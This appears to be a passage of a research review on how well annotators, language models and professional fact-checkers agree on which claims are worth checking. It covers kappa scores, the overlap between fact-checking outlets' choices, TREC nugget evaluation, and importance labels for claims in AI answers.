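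The answer options may explain part of this. For Question 5, annotators made a practical decision, and each option came with a reason: no need to check, too trivial for a professional, worth checking but not urgent, or very urgent. They were also told to consider their answers about falsehood, public interest and harm, but this can't be a complete explanation because they had often disagreed on those answers.

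However, some of that disagreement may have been about degree. Questions 2 to 4 used five-point scales from "definitely not" to "definitely". Fleiss' kappa counts "probably harmful" and "definitely harmful" as a complete disagreement, even though both annotators think the tweet is harmful. If the team calculated kappa on the full scales, the scores understate how often annotators chose the same side of the scale.

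Question 6 had a different problem. Annotators chose a single answer from eight, including "bad cure", "panic" and "rumor, or conspiracy". A tweet about a secret miracle cure could fit at least two of these, so two annotators who both considered it harmful to society might still count as disagreeing if they chose different answers.

Label frequency matters less here. About two thirds of the English tweets were labelled "not harmful" on question 6, while the answers to question 5 were spread more evenly, so chance agreement was higher on question 6 (about 46%, against 28%). Higher chance agreement lowers kappa for the same rate of identical answers. But if annotators had given identical answers to question 6 as often as they did to question 5, its kappa would still have been about 0.73. Most of the gap between 0.5 and 0.8 must therefore come from annotators agreeing less often on question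 6.

The pilot team was small and met regularly to discuss disputes and revise the guidelines, which probably raised agreement. Agreement was lower in a larger dataset from the same project, which CheckThat! used in 2022. Majer and Šnajder list a kappa of 0.75 for whether a tweet contains a claim and 0.7 for whether a professional should check it. Agreement on importance was still good, and the gap between it and agreement on verifiability was much smaller than in the pilot.

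### Why the scores vary so much

For *MM-Claims*, Cheema, Hakimov and colleagues (2022) had three people label each of 3,400 tweets with images about COVID-19, climate change or technology. A verifiable claim was check-worthy if it was harmful, up to date, or urgent or breaking news. Graduate students labelled the training data, and the researchers' colleagues labelled the test data. The researchers call these colleagues experts, but their expertise was in computer vision and the analysis of text with images rather than fact-checking.

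When annotators only had to choose between "claim" and "not a claim", alpha was 0.53 for the students and 0.57 for the experts. It fell to 0.39 and 0.47 when they also had to separate check-worthy claims from the rest. Alpha also fell, to 0.42 and 0.52, when the extra decision was whether the image was relevant to the claim, which has nothing to do with importance. So some of the drop for check-worthiness probably comes from adding another decision, rather than from the subjectivity of importance.

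Sometimes all three annotators each chose a different label. Cheema and colleagues gave these tweets the middle label, "claim but not check-worthy", because two annotators had seen a claim and only one had thought it worth checking. They also released a version of the dataset without unresolved conflicts, which has 320 fewer tweets.

For CheckIt, a dataset of 5,920 claims from tweets, Sundriyal and colleagues adapted six of the COVID-19 questions into yes/no form and based a final check-worthiness label on the answers. Three annotators worked through batches of 100 tweets, discussing unclear cases and changing the guidelines after each batch. Their average kappa of 0.73 comes from the last practice batch.

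Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues (2025), in *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings*, studied debates in the Israeli parliament. Three linguists labelled each claim as worth checking, not worth checking or not a factual proposition. Their average kappa was 0.58, and all three gave the same label to 57% of the sentences. These figures leave out some of the hardest material, because they cover only 65 of the 100 sentences set aside to measure agreement. On the other 35, the linguists had not agreed on what the claims were.

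The table below puts these results next to the datasets that Majer and Šnajder used. The last row is included for comparison, because its annotators judged only verifiability.

| Dataset | What annotators decided | Annotators | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 tweets, pilot | Should a professional fact-checker verify it? | Two to five per batch | Fleiss' kappa | 0.8 |
| CheckIt | Is the claim worth checking, given six yes/no questions? | Three, after several practice rounds | Cohen's kappa, average | 0.73 |
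| CheckThat! 2022, English tweets | Should a professional fact-checker verify it? | – | Fleiss' kappa | 0.7 |
| Israeli parliament | Worth checking, not worth checking or not factual? | Three linguists | Cohen's kappa, average | 0.58 |
| CheckThat! 2023, tweets with images | Is it worth fact-checking? | One expert, one new annotator | Cohen's kappa | 0.49 |
| MM-Claims, test data | No claim, claim or check-worthy claim? | Three of four researchers | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.47 |
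| Environmental Claims | Is there an explicit environmental claim? | – | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.47 |
| NewsClaims | Does it make a claim on one of four COVID-19 topics? | – | A Krippendorff coefficient | 0.41 |
| MM-Claims, training data | No claim, claim or check-worthy claim? | Three of nine graduate students | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.39 |
| ClaimBuster | Non-factual, unimportant or check-worthy? | 101 top-quality annotators | None | – |
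| PoliClaim, governors' speeches | Is there a verifiable claim? | – | Cohen's kappa | 0.69 |

Agreement scores for check-worthiness range from 0.39 to 0.8, so they overlap heavily with the scores for verifiability. NewsClaims and Environmental Claims have some of the lowest scores, even though their annotators mostly had to recognise a topic or a type of statement that the researchers had already decided was worth checking.

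Label frequency poorly explains at least some of the spread in kappa. In CheckIt, 65% of claims were check-worthy, and in the 2023 image set 38% of tweets were. These splits are almost equally uneven, so two annotators would agree by chance on 54% of items in CheckIt and 53% in the image set. The kappas of 0.73 for CheckIt and 0.49 for the image set therefore reflect a real difference in how often annotators agreed, roughly 88% of the time against 76%.

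Training is a more plausible cause. CheckIt's three annotators had revised the guidelines together over several rounds, while one of the two people who labelled the image set had practised on 50 tweets. MM-Claims gave the same guidelines to a group of researchers and a group of students. The researchers, who were closer to the project, agreed with each other more than the students did on all three measures. But the groups labelled different tweets, and the researchers may already have shared more assumptions.

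The wording of the question probably affects agreement too. Annotators agreed well when they had to decide whether a professional should check a tweet, or had specific questions to answer first. They agreed less when the instructions combined harm, urgency and being up to date in a single yes/no question, because two people can each apply a different part of it. However, the projects with more detailed questions also had intensive discussion among a few annotators. Separating the two causes would require giving comparable groups the same claims and training, and changing only the question.

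### Giving the guidelines to language models

Language models can partly test written guidelines because they don't have access to the meetings where annotators settle what the guidelines mean. Majer and Šnajder gave three models four versions of the instructions for each dataset. The shortest was just a question about whether the text contained a check-worthy claim. The second described the task and the labels, the third explained the labels or the general principles, and the longest added examples from the guidelines. The table shows F1 for GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of the three models.

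| Instructions | ClaimBuster | CheckThat! 2022 | Environmental Claims | NewsClaims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Task and labels | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| With explanations | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| With examples | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

A short definition helped a lot for environmental claims, where the model could hardly have guessed what the researchers were looking for, but more detail made the results worse. For NewsClaims, the bare question worked best, which Majer and Šnajder suggest is because the guidelines only list four topics and never mention check-worthiness. For the CheckThat! tweets, they had combined several reasons for saying "no" (a joke, an uninteresting claim, a claim too trivial for a professional) into one negative label, which made the rule harder to apply.

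The ClaimBuster result has two weaknesses as evidence that a model can learn from good instructions which claims matter. The test used only the 1,032 sentences on which three experts had agreed, so it left out the disputed cases. The dataset had also been public for years, so the GPT models may have seen the answers during training. Majer and Šnajder suspect this partly because Llama 3 8B, a small open model, did about as well as the GPT models on other datasets but fell behind on this one.

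All three models labeled the same 14 CheckThat! tweets "check-worthy" when the gold label was "not check-worthy", regardless of how detailed the instructions were. One of these tweets contrasted $14,000 fines for businesses that broke a vaccine mandate with $450,000 payments to people who had crossed the border illegally. It contains two specific figures about a heated political subject, and many fact-checkers would probably call it check-worthy. When a close vote or one person decided the gold label, a model's "error" may be the same kind of disagreement that occurs between annotators.

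Goldin and colleagues had less success with prompts. On 56 parliamentary sentences, GPT-4 and GPT-4o never exceeded an average kappa of 0.28 with the linguists, even when given definitions and examples. The definitions were probably part of the problem. They described "worth checking" as any claim that someone could verify or debunk, and grouped unverifiable opinions with unimportant claims under "not worth checking". Smaller Hebrew models trained on thousands of the project's labels reached about 0.6, as high as the linguists' agreement with each other. The labels therefore seem to follow a consistent standard that the written definitions don't capture. The GPT models in both studies are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may do better with the same instructions.

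Majer and Šnajder also ranked claims by how confident each model was that they were check-worthy. On the CheckThat! tweets, GPT-4 Turbo's yes/no answers often differed from the gold labels, but the labels marked nine of its ten top-ranked tweets as check-worthy. Its ranking was less reliable further down, where most of its disagreements with the annotators occurred, so fact-checkers with time for only a few claims would have found the list more useful than its F1 of under 0.6 suggests. The weaker models did worse even at the top of their lists, with six correct out of ten for GPT-3.5 and two for Llama.

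## Do professional fact-checkers choose the same claims?

Full Fact left the question of importance to professional fact-checkers, who decide every day which claims to check. If different organisations mostly chose the same claims, their published work could serve as a gold standard for check-worthiness. CheckThat! used FactCheck.org's choices as its gold standard in 2018 and 2019.

### Nine outlets and four debates

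*A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* (Gencheva, Koychev and colleagues, 2017) draws on what nine outlets published about the four televised debates of the 2016 US election. The outlets included the specialist sites PolitiFact and FactCheck.org and general newsrooms such as CNN and The New York Times. The researchers counted a sentence as chosen if an outlet commented on the accuracy of any part of it.

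The transcripts contain 5,415 sentences. On average, an outlet chose 3.4% of them. The last column of the table approximates the result of all nine outlets picking sentences at random at that rate.

| Outlets that chose the sentence | Sentences | Expected from random picks |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 880 | 1,460 |
| Exactly one | 492 | 1,260 |
| At least two | 388 | 195 |
| At least five | 57 | Fewer than 1 |
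| All nine | 1 | 0 |

Gencheva and colleagues don't report an agreement score, but their counts are enough to calculate one. Nine outlets form 36 pairs, which gives 194,940 comparisons across all the sentences. The outlets in a pair made different choices in 10,190 of these, so raw agreement is 94.8%. Chance would produce 93.4% agreement, because outlets don't check most sentences. Fleiss' kappa is therefore (0.948 − 0.934) / (1 − 0.934), or about 0.21.

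When one outlet picked a sentence, another outlet picked it 24% of the time, seven times the base rate of 3.4%. The outlets' choices therefore overlap far more than they would by chance, but an outlet still passes over most of the sentences another one picks.

Some of the disagreement arises because some outlets chose more sentences than others. NPR, the American public radio network, chose 371, while The Washington Post chose 95. Even if all nine outlets had ranked the sentences of each debate in the same order and differed only in how many they chose, kappa would have been only about 0.71. The actual kappa was 0.21, and most of the difference must come from outlets choosing different sentences.

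But if a candidate repeats a claim and two outlets attach their fact-checks to different occasions, this counts as a disagreement even though they checked the same claim. On the other hand, some of the agreement comes from greetings and questions that nobody would check. If half the sentences were like this and no outlet chose any of them, kappa for the other half would be 0.18.

Gencheva and colleagues also trained software to predict which claims each outlet would choose. Training on all nine outlets' choices usually worked better than training on the target outlet's alone, which they interpret as a sign that the outlets share principles. But the combined data contain many more examples of chosen claims, which could explain some of the improvement.

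### Other comparisons

*“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared PolitiFact with Snopes, a site that covers online rumours of all kinds. Of the 11,639 claims that Snopes checked between January 2016 and August 2022, only 749 (6.4%) had a match among PolitiFact's 10,710. Software found the matches by comparing wording. In a test on claims that people had matched by hand, about a quarter of the software's matches were wrong, and it missed about three in ten real ones. These errors roughly cancel out in the total, so the true overlap is probably low too.

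The hand-matched claims came from a 2018 study by Lim, who compared fact-checks of the 2016 presidential candidates. According to the appendix to Lee and colleagues' study, PolitiFact had published 1,178 fact-checks and The Washington Post 325, with 77 claims in common. That is 24% of the Post's claims but 7% of PolitiFact's, so an overlap percentage means little unless readers know which outlet's total it is based on.

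The answer also depends on what counts as the same claim. *Lost in translation* (2023), a study of fact-checks in many languages, matched claims by similarity of meaning. Raising the similarity threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced the share of fact-checks with at least one match from 32% to 7%. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) found that 6% of 118,112 claims checked by 39 organisations overlapped with another organisation's.

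Overlap was much higher when one outlet tried to cover everything. During Donald Trump's first presidency, The Washington Post built a database of 30,573 of his false or misleading statements. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, searched it for 513 of Trump's statements that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse, and found 77% of them. They also searched two other sites for the claims in a random sample of 100 PolitiFact checks of Trump.

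| Claims chosen by | Share also checked by | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| One of nine outlets, 2016 debates | Another of the nine, on average | 24% |
| The Washington Post, 2016 candidates | PolitiFact | 24% |
| PolitiFact, 2016 candidates | The Washington Post | 7% |
| PolitiFact, President Trump | The Washington Post's database | 77% |
| PolitiFact, President Trump | FactCheck.org | 21% |
| PolitiFact, President Trump | Snopes | 8% |
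| Snopes, all subjects | PolitiFact | 6% |

The low figures for Snopes probably reflect the subjects it covers more than any disagreement about political claims. But even outlets that follow the same politicians often write about different topics. *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality* (2024) examined three American and three Indian organisations. Within 15-day windows, organisations in the same country covered almost the same leading politicians, but about half of the articles had little overlap in topic with those of other organisations.

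Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, started with 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours about the 2022 US midterm elections, which other researchers had collected without regard to whether anyone had checked them. They searched Google for fact-checks from outlets that a ratings site considered credible and unbiased. They found none for 72 of the rumours and 164 for the other 63, an average of 2.6 each.

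Fact-checkers were much more likely to cover some types of rumour than others. They covered all nine rumours about statistically improbable results, but only six of the 32 about people being prevented from voting. This looks like a shared preference for certain kinds of claim, although rumours about improbable results may also be easier to check.

### Choosing claims and judging them

Fact-checking outlets can choose different claims and still agree about the facts. In Markowitz and colleagues' sample of 100 claims, FactCheck.org and Snopes never contradicted PolitiFact's verdict on a claim they had also covered. Outlets agreed less on how bad a falsehood was. PolitiFact's and The Washington Post's severity ratings of the same 109 statements had a correlation of only 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match.

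Lee and colleagues found different ratings for 228 of their 749 matched claims, and then read these cases to find out why:

- In 98 cases, the sites used different rating categories.
- In 59, they focused on different parts of the claim.
- In 57, the claims were similar but not the same.
- In 13, Snopes had called a claim unproven and PolitiFact had debunked it.
- In one, the verdicts really did conflict.

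Snopes and PolitiFact disagreed about a claim that Ben Carson, a Republican politician, had called for deporting "anyone" involved in voter fraud. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim mostly true, while PolitiFact thought it could include any American and rated the claim mostly false.

This high agreement may not extend to claims that only one outlet chose, since two outlets are more likely to pick the same claim if it is plainly false. On broader political questions, fact-checkers can differ in both the claims they choose and the verdicts they reach. Marietta, Barker and Bowser (2015), in *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics*, studied how three American sites treated climate change, racism and the national debt. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the sites agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact assessed the influence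 of racism.

### Why an unchecked claim is not a "no"

ClaimBuster annotators had read every sentence they called unimportant. When an outlet publishes nothing about a sentence, however, its staff may have considered it trivial, run out of time, covered the same claim the week before or never noticed it. Gencheva and colleagues attribute the low agreement in the debate data to outlets following their own editorial lines rather than trying to be exhaustive.

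Markowitz and colleagues describe how the outlets' selection rules also differ. PolitiFact asks whether a statement is verifiable, significant and likely to be repeated, whether it seems misleading, and whether a typical person would wonder if it was true. Snopes mainly checks what its readers are interested in. FactCheck.org looks for claims of national significance and usually drops those that appear to be true.

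Because staff time is limited, outlets can check largely different claims even if their editors mostly agree about which ones matter. Suppose all nine outlets had agreed on a list of about 780 debate sentences worth checking, and each had picked its share at random. Any two would have overlapped by only about 24%, the same as in the real data. This can't be the whole explanation, because the outlets together chose 880 sentences, and they agreed on some of them far more often than they would have by picking at random.

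The kappa of 0.21 is therefore not comparable with the scores of 0.39 to 0.8 for annotators who directly judged the check-worthiness of every item. To test whether editors disagree more than annotators do, researchers would have to give editors the same list of claims and ask for a decision on each.

### What missing labels do to training data

A dataset that labels every unchecked sentence "not check-worthy" turns these differences between outlets into errors. FactCheck.org chose 167 sentences from the four debates. A dataset based only on its choices would label 713 sentences "not check-worthy" even though at least one other outlet had checked them. Measured against that dataset, software that flagged exactly the 880 sentences chosen by any of the nine outlets would have a precision of 19%.

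The same problem produces contradictory labels for similar statements. Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection as Positive Unlabelled Learning*, found two similar statements in one document. One was that the unemployment rate was at its lowest in "so many decades", and the other was that new unemployment claims were near their lowest in "almost half a century". Only the second was labelled check-worthy.

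Kartal, Kutlu and Guvenen (2020), in *Too Many Claims to Fact-Check*, give an even closer pair from a 2016 debate. Trump's "I was against the war in Iraq" was labelled check-worthy, while "I did not support the war in Iraq", seven lines earlier, was not. They note that being against a war might imply some action that not supporting it does not. A simpler explanation is that a fact-checker needs to quote a repeated claim only once. That is sensible in an article, but software trained on the labels is then trained to separate the two sentences by a difference that may not exist. Kartal and colleagues suggest collecting a reason with each label, which would help separate mistakes from differences of opinion.

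To estimate how many labels were missing, Wright and Augenstein had two experts relabel the 100 statements from political speeches that their models ranked as most check-worthy. Only about a third of the statements the experts marked as check-worthy had a positive label in the original data. For similar samples from Wikipedia and Twitter, the figure was over 80%.

However, the experts marked any checkable claim, important or not. The two thirds without a positive label therefore include trivial claims that an editor would have rejected and important ones that nobody got round to checking.

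Wright and Augenstein tried to correct for missing labels with positive-unlabelled learning, a method that treats unmarked examples as unknown instead of negative. A first model estimates f, the chance that a given sentence would have been marked. The method also needs c, the share of all check-worthy sentences that were marked, which it estimates from the model's average score on known positives. For an unmarked sentence,

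chance of being check-worthy = (1 − c) / c × f / (1 − f)

If fact-checkers mark a quarter of check-worthy sentences and the model estimates a 10% chance that an unmarked sentence would have been marked, the estimated chance that the sentence is check-worthy is 3 × 0.11, or about 33%. A second model then trains on that sentence as one third positive and two thirds negative.

This improved results slightly on Wikipedia and Twitter but made them much worse on political speeches, where mean average precision, which is higher when a model ranks check-worthy sentences near the top, fell from 33% to 19%. One likely reason is that the formula assumes the marked sentences are a random sample of the check-worthy ones, whereas fact-checkers look for claims that seem false or newsworthy. The test labels also had the same gaps as the training labels, so a model that correctly identified an important but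 unchecked claim would have lost points.

### The charge of selection bias

Critics have long argued that American fact-checkers scrutinise Republicans more than Democrats. In a 2011 article cited by Marietta and colleagues, Eric Ostermeier suggested possible selection bias because PolitiFact rated Republican statements false at three times the rate of Democratic ones. The gap could mean that Republicans made more false statements, or that PolitiFact picked more of their dubious statements to check. The published ratings can't distinguish between these explanations because the statements weren't chosen at random.

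PolitiFact's founder, Bill Adair, has answered the charge of partisan bias by saying that news judgement determines what the site checks and that it aims for a balance between the parties (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024, *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*). Greene and colleagues tested the charge by counting PolitiFact's checks of every member of Congress from 2018 to 2021, including the many who were never checked. After allowing for prominence and other factors, Republicans received about 0.03 more checks a year than Democrats, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Party leaders received about two more a year than other members. A fifth of the members accounted for 90% of the checks.

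Wack and colleagues found that fact-checkers covered 52% of the 2022 election rumours spread mainly by the right and 21% of those spread mainly by the left. But only 19 rumours were spread mainly by the left, and the gap shrank once the researchers accounted for the type of claim.

These results count against a simple preference for checking Republicans, at least among members of Congress. They don't rule out a subtler bias, because an outlet could check both parties equally often but pick the weakest statements from only one. Greene and colleagues recommend that fact-checkers add a random sample of politicians and document which statements they considered. Such records would also help people who build datasets distinguish claims that a fact-checker decided not to check from claims that nobody looked at.

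## Do annotators agree on which claims matter in an AI system's answer?

A fact-checker watching a debate has to guess what the public wants to know. Someone evaluating an AI model's answer can read the user's question and count a claim as important only if the person who asked needs it. This narrower meaning should make agreement easier, but AI answers contain many claims, and many of them don't answer the question directly. *WildClaims* applied an extraction method that keeps only verifiable claims to 3,000 real ChatGPT conversations and found an average of 12 claims per reply and 30 per conversation.

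Only a third of the user messages in these conversations asked for information, and the rest asked for stories, edits, plans and so on. After a man punched him in an Ontario park, one user asked ChatGPT for a fake lawsuit for two dollars. The draft relied on a "Torture Act" that doesn't exist. Whether that error matters depends on whether the user wanted a joke or a template, and an annotator can't tell which from the conversation.

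### Vital and okay nuggets

Evaluators of question-answering software faced this problem long before chatbots. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs TREC, a yearly series of shared tests for search technology. In 2003 TREC added a task in which many teams answered open-ended "definition" questions (Ellen Voorhees, NIST *Proceedings*, 2003). These questions have no single correct answer, so TREC needed a way to score partial answers.

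*Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) quotes the original procedure for nugget evaluation. An assessor first listed facts about the topic, called nuggets, each specific enough that she could tell whether an answer contained it. She then marked each nugget as "vital" if an answer couldn't be good without it, or "okay" if it was nice to have but not necessary. Only vital nuggets counted towards recall, the share of the required content that an answer covered. An okay nugget only allowed the answer to be a little longer without losing points.

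Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, argued that this two-way split made the scores unstable. On many TREC questions, the median system scored zero. They proposed asking several assessors and grading each nugget by how many of them called it vital. Here is an invented example with five assessors, A to E:

| Nugget about the physicist Enrico Fermi | Who calls it vital | Weight |
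|---|---|---|
| He led the team that built the first nuclear reactor. | A, B, C, D, E | 1.0 |
| He won the Nobel Prize in Physics. | A, B, C, D | 0.8 |
| He left Italy because of its race laws. | B, C | 0.4 |
| He was born in Rome. | C | 0.2 |

Suppose an answer contains only the last two facts. If A, D or E is the only assessor, the answer's recall is zero. With B it is one out of three, and with C it is two out of four. Weighted recall is 0.6 out of a possible 2.4, or 25%, and depends much less on any one person.

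TREC first used this scheme on a large scale in 2006. Scores became more stable and separated the systems better, with little extra work, but two assessors could still disagree about a nugget as often as before. The weights also don't show why assessors disagreed. A weight of 0.4 could mean that all five assessors found a fact fairly useful, but only two set a threshold low enough to count it. It could also mean that two wanted a biography and three wanted the physics, in which case 0.4 is the wrong weight for all five.

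The idea came from the pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004 to evaluate summaries. Several people summarise the same text, and a piece of information gets more weight the more of their summaries include it. The writers show what they think is important by what they include, so nobody has to rate it separately. As with fact-checkers' published choices, though, an omission may only mean that the writer ran out of space.

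### Human assessors and GPT-4o at TREC 2024

TREC returned to nuggets in 2024 for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for documents and writes an answer based on them. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, compared NIST's assessors with GPT-4o. The questions came from Bing search logs and needed answers of up to 400 words. On 20 topics, assessors wrote the nuggets themselves, taking about two and a half hours per topic. On another 36, they spent about an hour per topic correcting a list that GPT-4o had drafted without importance labels. GPT-4o also made its own lists for all 56 topics and labelled each nugget's importance without help.

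| Topics | Nuggets per topic | Share called vital | Vital nuggets per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 topics, assessors' own nuggets | 13.7 | 59% | 8.1 |
| Same 20 topics, GPT-4o | 18.7 | 70% | 13.1 |
| 36 topics, nuggets that assessors edited | 14.1 | 61% | 8.6 |
| Same 36 topics, GPT-4o | 18.2 | 66% | 12.0 |

Pradeep and colleagues conclude that people are more conservative than GPT-4o about calling a nugget vital. The procedure may explain part of the difference. GPT-4o's prompt told it to keep the most vital nuggets, and the software then cut each list to 20, which mostly removed nuggets labelled okay. GPT-4o and the assessors also labelled different lists. Testing whether GPT-4o has a lower threshold would require having it label the assessors' nuggets.

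One topic asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, the exchange of goods and enslaved people between Europe, Africa and the Americas. GPT-4o labeled the nugget that rulers waged wars to capture more slaves as "vital". The assessor listed a similar nugget, that rulers sold war captives to European traders, but labeled it only "okay". Both labels seem defensible, because the short question doesn't make clear whether the user wanted the main point or the details.

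These differences hardly affect the overall ranking of systems. Pradeep and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. If there are no ties, (1 + tau) / 2 is the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order. When they scored only vital nuggets, tau between the fully automatic ranking and the assessors' was 0.89 for the edited lists and 0.73 for the handwritten ones, so about 94% and 86% of pairs were in the same order. When they counted all nuggets equally, tau was only slightly higher, at 0.90 and 0.76, so the importance labels added little disagreement to the overall rankings.

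On individual questions the rankings matched much less well. For the topics with edited lists, tau averaged 0.49, meaning the rankings agreed on the order of about three in four pairs of systems. It rose to 0.66 when GPT-4o only judged which of the assessors' nuggets each answer contained. So a good part of the disagreement came from which nuggets were on the list and which of them were vital. Averaging over dozens of questions cancels out much of this disagreement, which helps in comparing systems overall but not in finding what was wrong with a particular answer.

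The study doesn't show how much people agree with each other, because the same assessor prepared a topic's nuggets and judged the answers for it. This kept the interpretation of each nugget consistent, but the "human" ranking for any topic reflects one person's view of what was vital.

Other recent schemes try to make up for an incomplete list. In *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025), assessors prepared questions that a good report should answer and marked them "ok" or "vital". They could also mark another nugget as crucial if a system's report contained something essential that they had not thought of. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) uses must-have and should-have nuggets and adds an "avoid" category for information that is wrong or off-topic, so annotators also have to agree on what an answer should leave out.

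### Main, Sub and Irrelevant claims

Nuggets describe what an answer should contain. To judge how serious an error is, evaluators also need to know how important each claim in the answer is. JSFactCheckBench, the Japanese benchmark by Niwa and colleagues, has importance labels for 1,913 claims. The researchers started with 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. They collected two answers to each question from a pool of eleven language models, and used one of the eleven to split the answers into atomic claims. Three professional annotators then read each question and answer and labelled every claim for accuracy and importance, taking about three minutes per claim.

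The importance label depends only on the question. For "Is it free to call an ambulance in Japan?", the guidelines give these examples:

| Label | Meaning | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Directly answers at least part of the question | Calling an ambulance is generally free of charge. | 25% |
| Sub | Gives related information | Treatment at the receiving hospital may incur a fee. | 65% |
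| Irrelevant | Is off the topic of the question | Japanese fire engines are red. | 9% |

Annotators label a claim Main if it would stand on its own as an answer, even an incorrect or useless one. For example, "I do not know" is Main when the question asks for the capital of Japan.

Majority vote settled 97% of the importance labels, and two other annotators discussed the rest. The 97% is weak evidence of close agreement, because three people choosing among three labels always produce a majority unless each picks a different one. If the annotators had labelled at random, with the label frequencies in the table, they would have failed to produce a majority on only 6 × 0.25 × 0.65 × 0.09, or about 9% of claims, and majority vote would have settled the other 91%. Any two annotators could have agreed on anywhere from about a third of the claims, if every majority was two to one, to 97%, if every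 majority was unanimous.

A second check is more informative. Two new annotators relabelled 50 of the claims, and both matched the original label on 48 of them (96%). This is raw agreement, so it isn't comparable with the kappas for check-worthiness. Because 65% of claims are Sub, three sets of random labels would all match about 30% of the time. The sample is also small, and the rate for the whole dataset could plausibly be from 87% to 99%. One of the three sets was the result of a vote, which makes it steadier than one person's judgement. Still, even at 87%, a rough correction for chance gives a kappa above 0.8, so the annotators probably agreed closely.

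The guidelines make this agreement easier to reach by giving annotators a simpler judgment to make. Annotators can mostly tell from a sentence's meaning whether it would stand as an answer, and many of the questions are yes-or-no questions, such as whether drinking baking soda cures cancer. As a result, the middle category, Sub, is very broad. It includes the fee for treatment, even though someone who can't afford a hospital bill might care more about that than about the free ambulance. It also includes the date when Tokyo became the capital, in an answer about what the capital is. The labels show what role a claim plays in an answer, but not what would happen if the user believed a false claim.

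Niwa and colleagues gave six models each claim with text from the web page the annotators had cited, and asked whether the page supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. All six did worse on Main claims than on Sub claims, so even these simple labels show a difference that an overall score would hide.

| Model | Accuracy, all claims | Main | Sub | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.746 | 0.670 | 0.770 | 0.100 |
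| GPT-5.1 | 0.741 | 0.707 | 0.747 | 0.040 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.741 | 0.710 | 0.746 | 0.036 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.741 | 0.697 | 0.754 | 0.057 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.699 | 0.648 | 0.725 | 0.077 |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.648 | 0.563 | 0.687 | 0.124 |

The gap is statistically significant for Sonnet 5, Mistral-Nemo-Ja and Llama-3.1-Swallow. The proportions of true, false and undecided claims were almost the same for Main and Sub claims, so they don't explain the gap. It may arise because the questions come from rumours, so the Main claims concern the point that people had got wrong.

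Sonnet 5 has the highest overall accuracy, but only because there are about two and a half times as many Sub claims as Main ones. If both groups counted equally, it would rank fourth. The top four models have very similar accuracy, so neither ranking means much, but deciding how much each group matters can change which model looks best.

### Broader definitions of importance

*Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) used a vaguer scale. Ten people familiar with fact-checking, from master's students to professors, labelled the claims in 94 ChatGPT answers as most important, intermediate or not important to the answer. They labelled 419 of the 678 claims most important and only 32 not important. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that users care about almost the whole answer. But the annotators were researchers judging on users' behalf, and Wang and colleagues had assumed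 from the start that users want to know whether every factual claim in an answer is true.

The annotators worked in pairs. They labelled separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed, brought in a third person for difficult cases, and discarded any that remained unresolved. The published labels therefore don't record any disagreement. In a pilot on ten answers, Wang and colleagues had found it hard to reach high agreement, especially on how to split text into claims, which evidence to collect and whether the evidence supported a claim. They don't list importance among the problems. It may have caused little trouble, or annotators may have had little room to disagree because 95% of claims fall into the top two levels of the scale.

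In *WildClaims*, two of the researchers labelled 200 claims from ChatGPT's replies. They counted a claim as check-worthy if it was worth checking and needed an outside source. Half of the claims came from a method that prompts a model for factual claims, and the other half from a method that keeps only verifiable ones. Kappa was 0.67 for the first half and 0.58 for the second, with the two annotators disagreeing on about 16 and 20 claims out of 100. That difference is too small to mean much in samples of this size. Both scores are within the range for political speeches and tweets, so the conversation around a claim didn't noticeably improve agreement.

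The researchers also had GPT-4.1 label the claims, using two prompts based on earlier work on check-worthiness. Among the claims from the stricter extraction method, it marked 91% as check-worthy with a simple ClaimBuster-style prompt and 52% with a prompt based on Majer and Šnajder's study. Human annotators had marked 64% of their sample. Two careful annotators who interpreted "worth checking" in these two ways would have disagreed on at least 39% of the claims.

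None of these annotators had asked the questions themselves. *EXPERTQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) recruited people with formal training and at least three years of work experience in their field to write questions that had come up at work or that they were curious about. The resulting set has 2,177 questions in 32 fields. The same expert who wrote a question then rated each sentence of the AI answers to it as very relevant, a bit relevant, not too important or uninformative. Between 30% and 40% of the sentences were rated less than very relevant, and some only restated the question.

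This is probably the best way to find out what a particular user needs, because nobody has to guess the purpose of the question. But with one expert per question, it can't show whether a colleague would have chosen differently. Malaviya and colleagues acknowledge that experts in the same field can disagree about some of the properties they rated. They reviewed the labels for 60 engineering questions and 60 medicine questions, and agreed with the experts more than 85% of the time for most properties. However, they could already see the labels, and agreeing with a label is easier than choosing the same one independently.

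| Study | Top label | Share of items with it | Evidence of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pradeep and colleagues | Vital | 59–61% | None between people |
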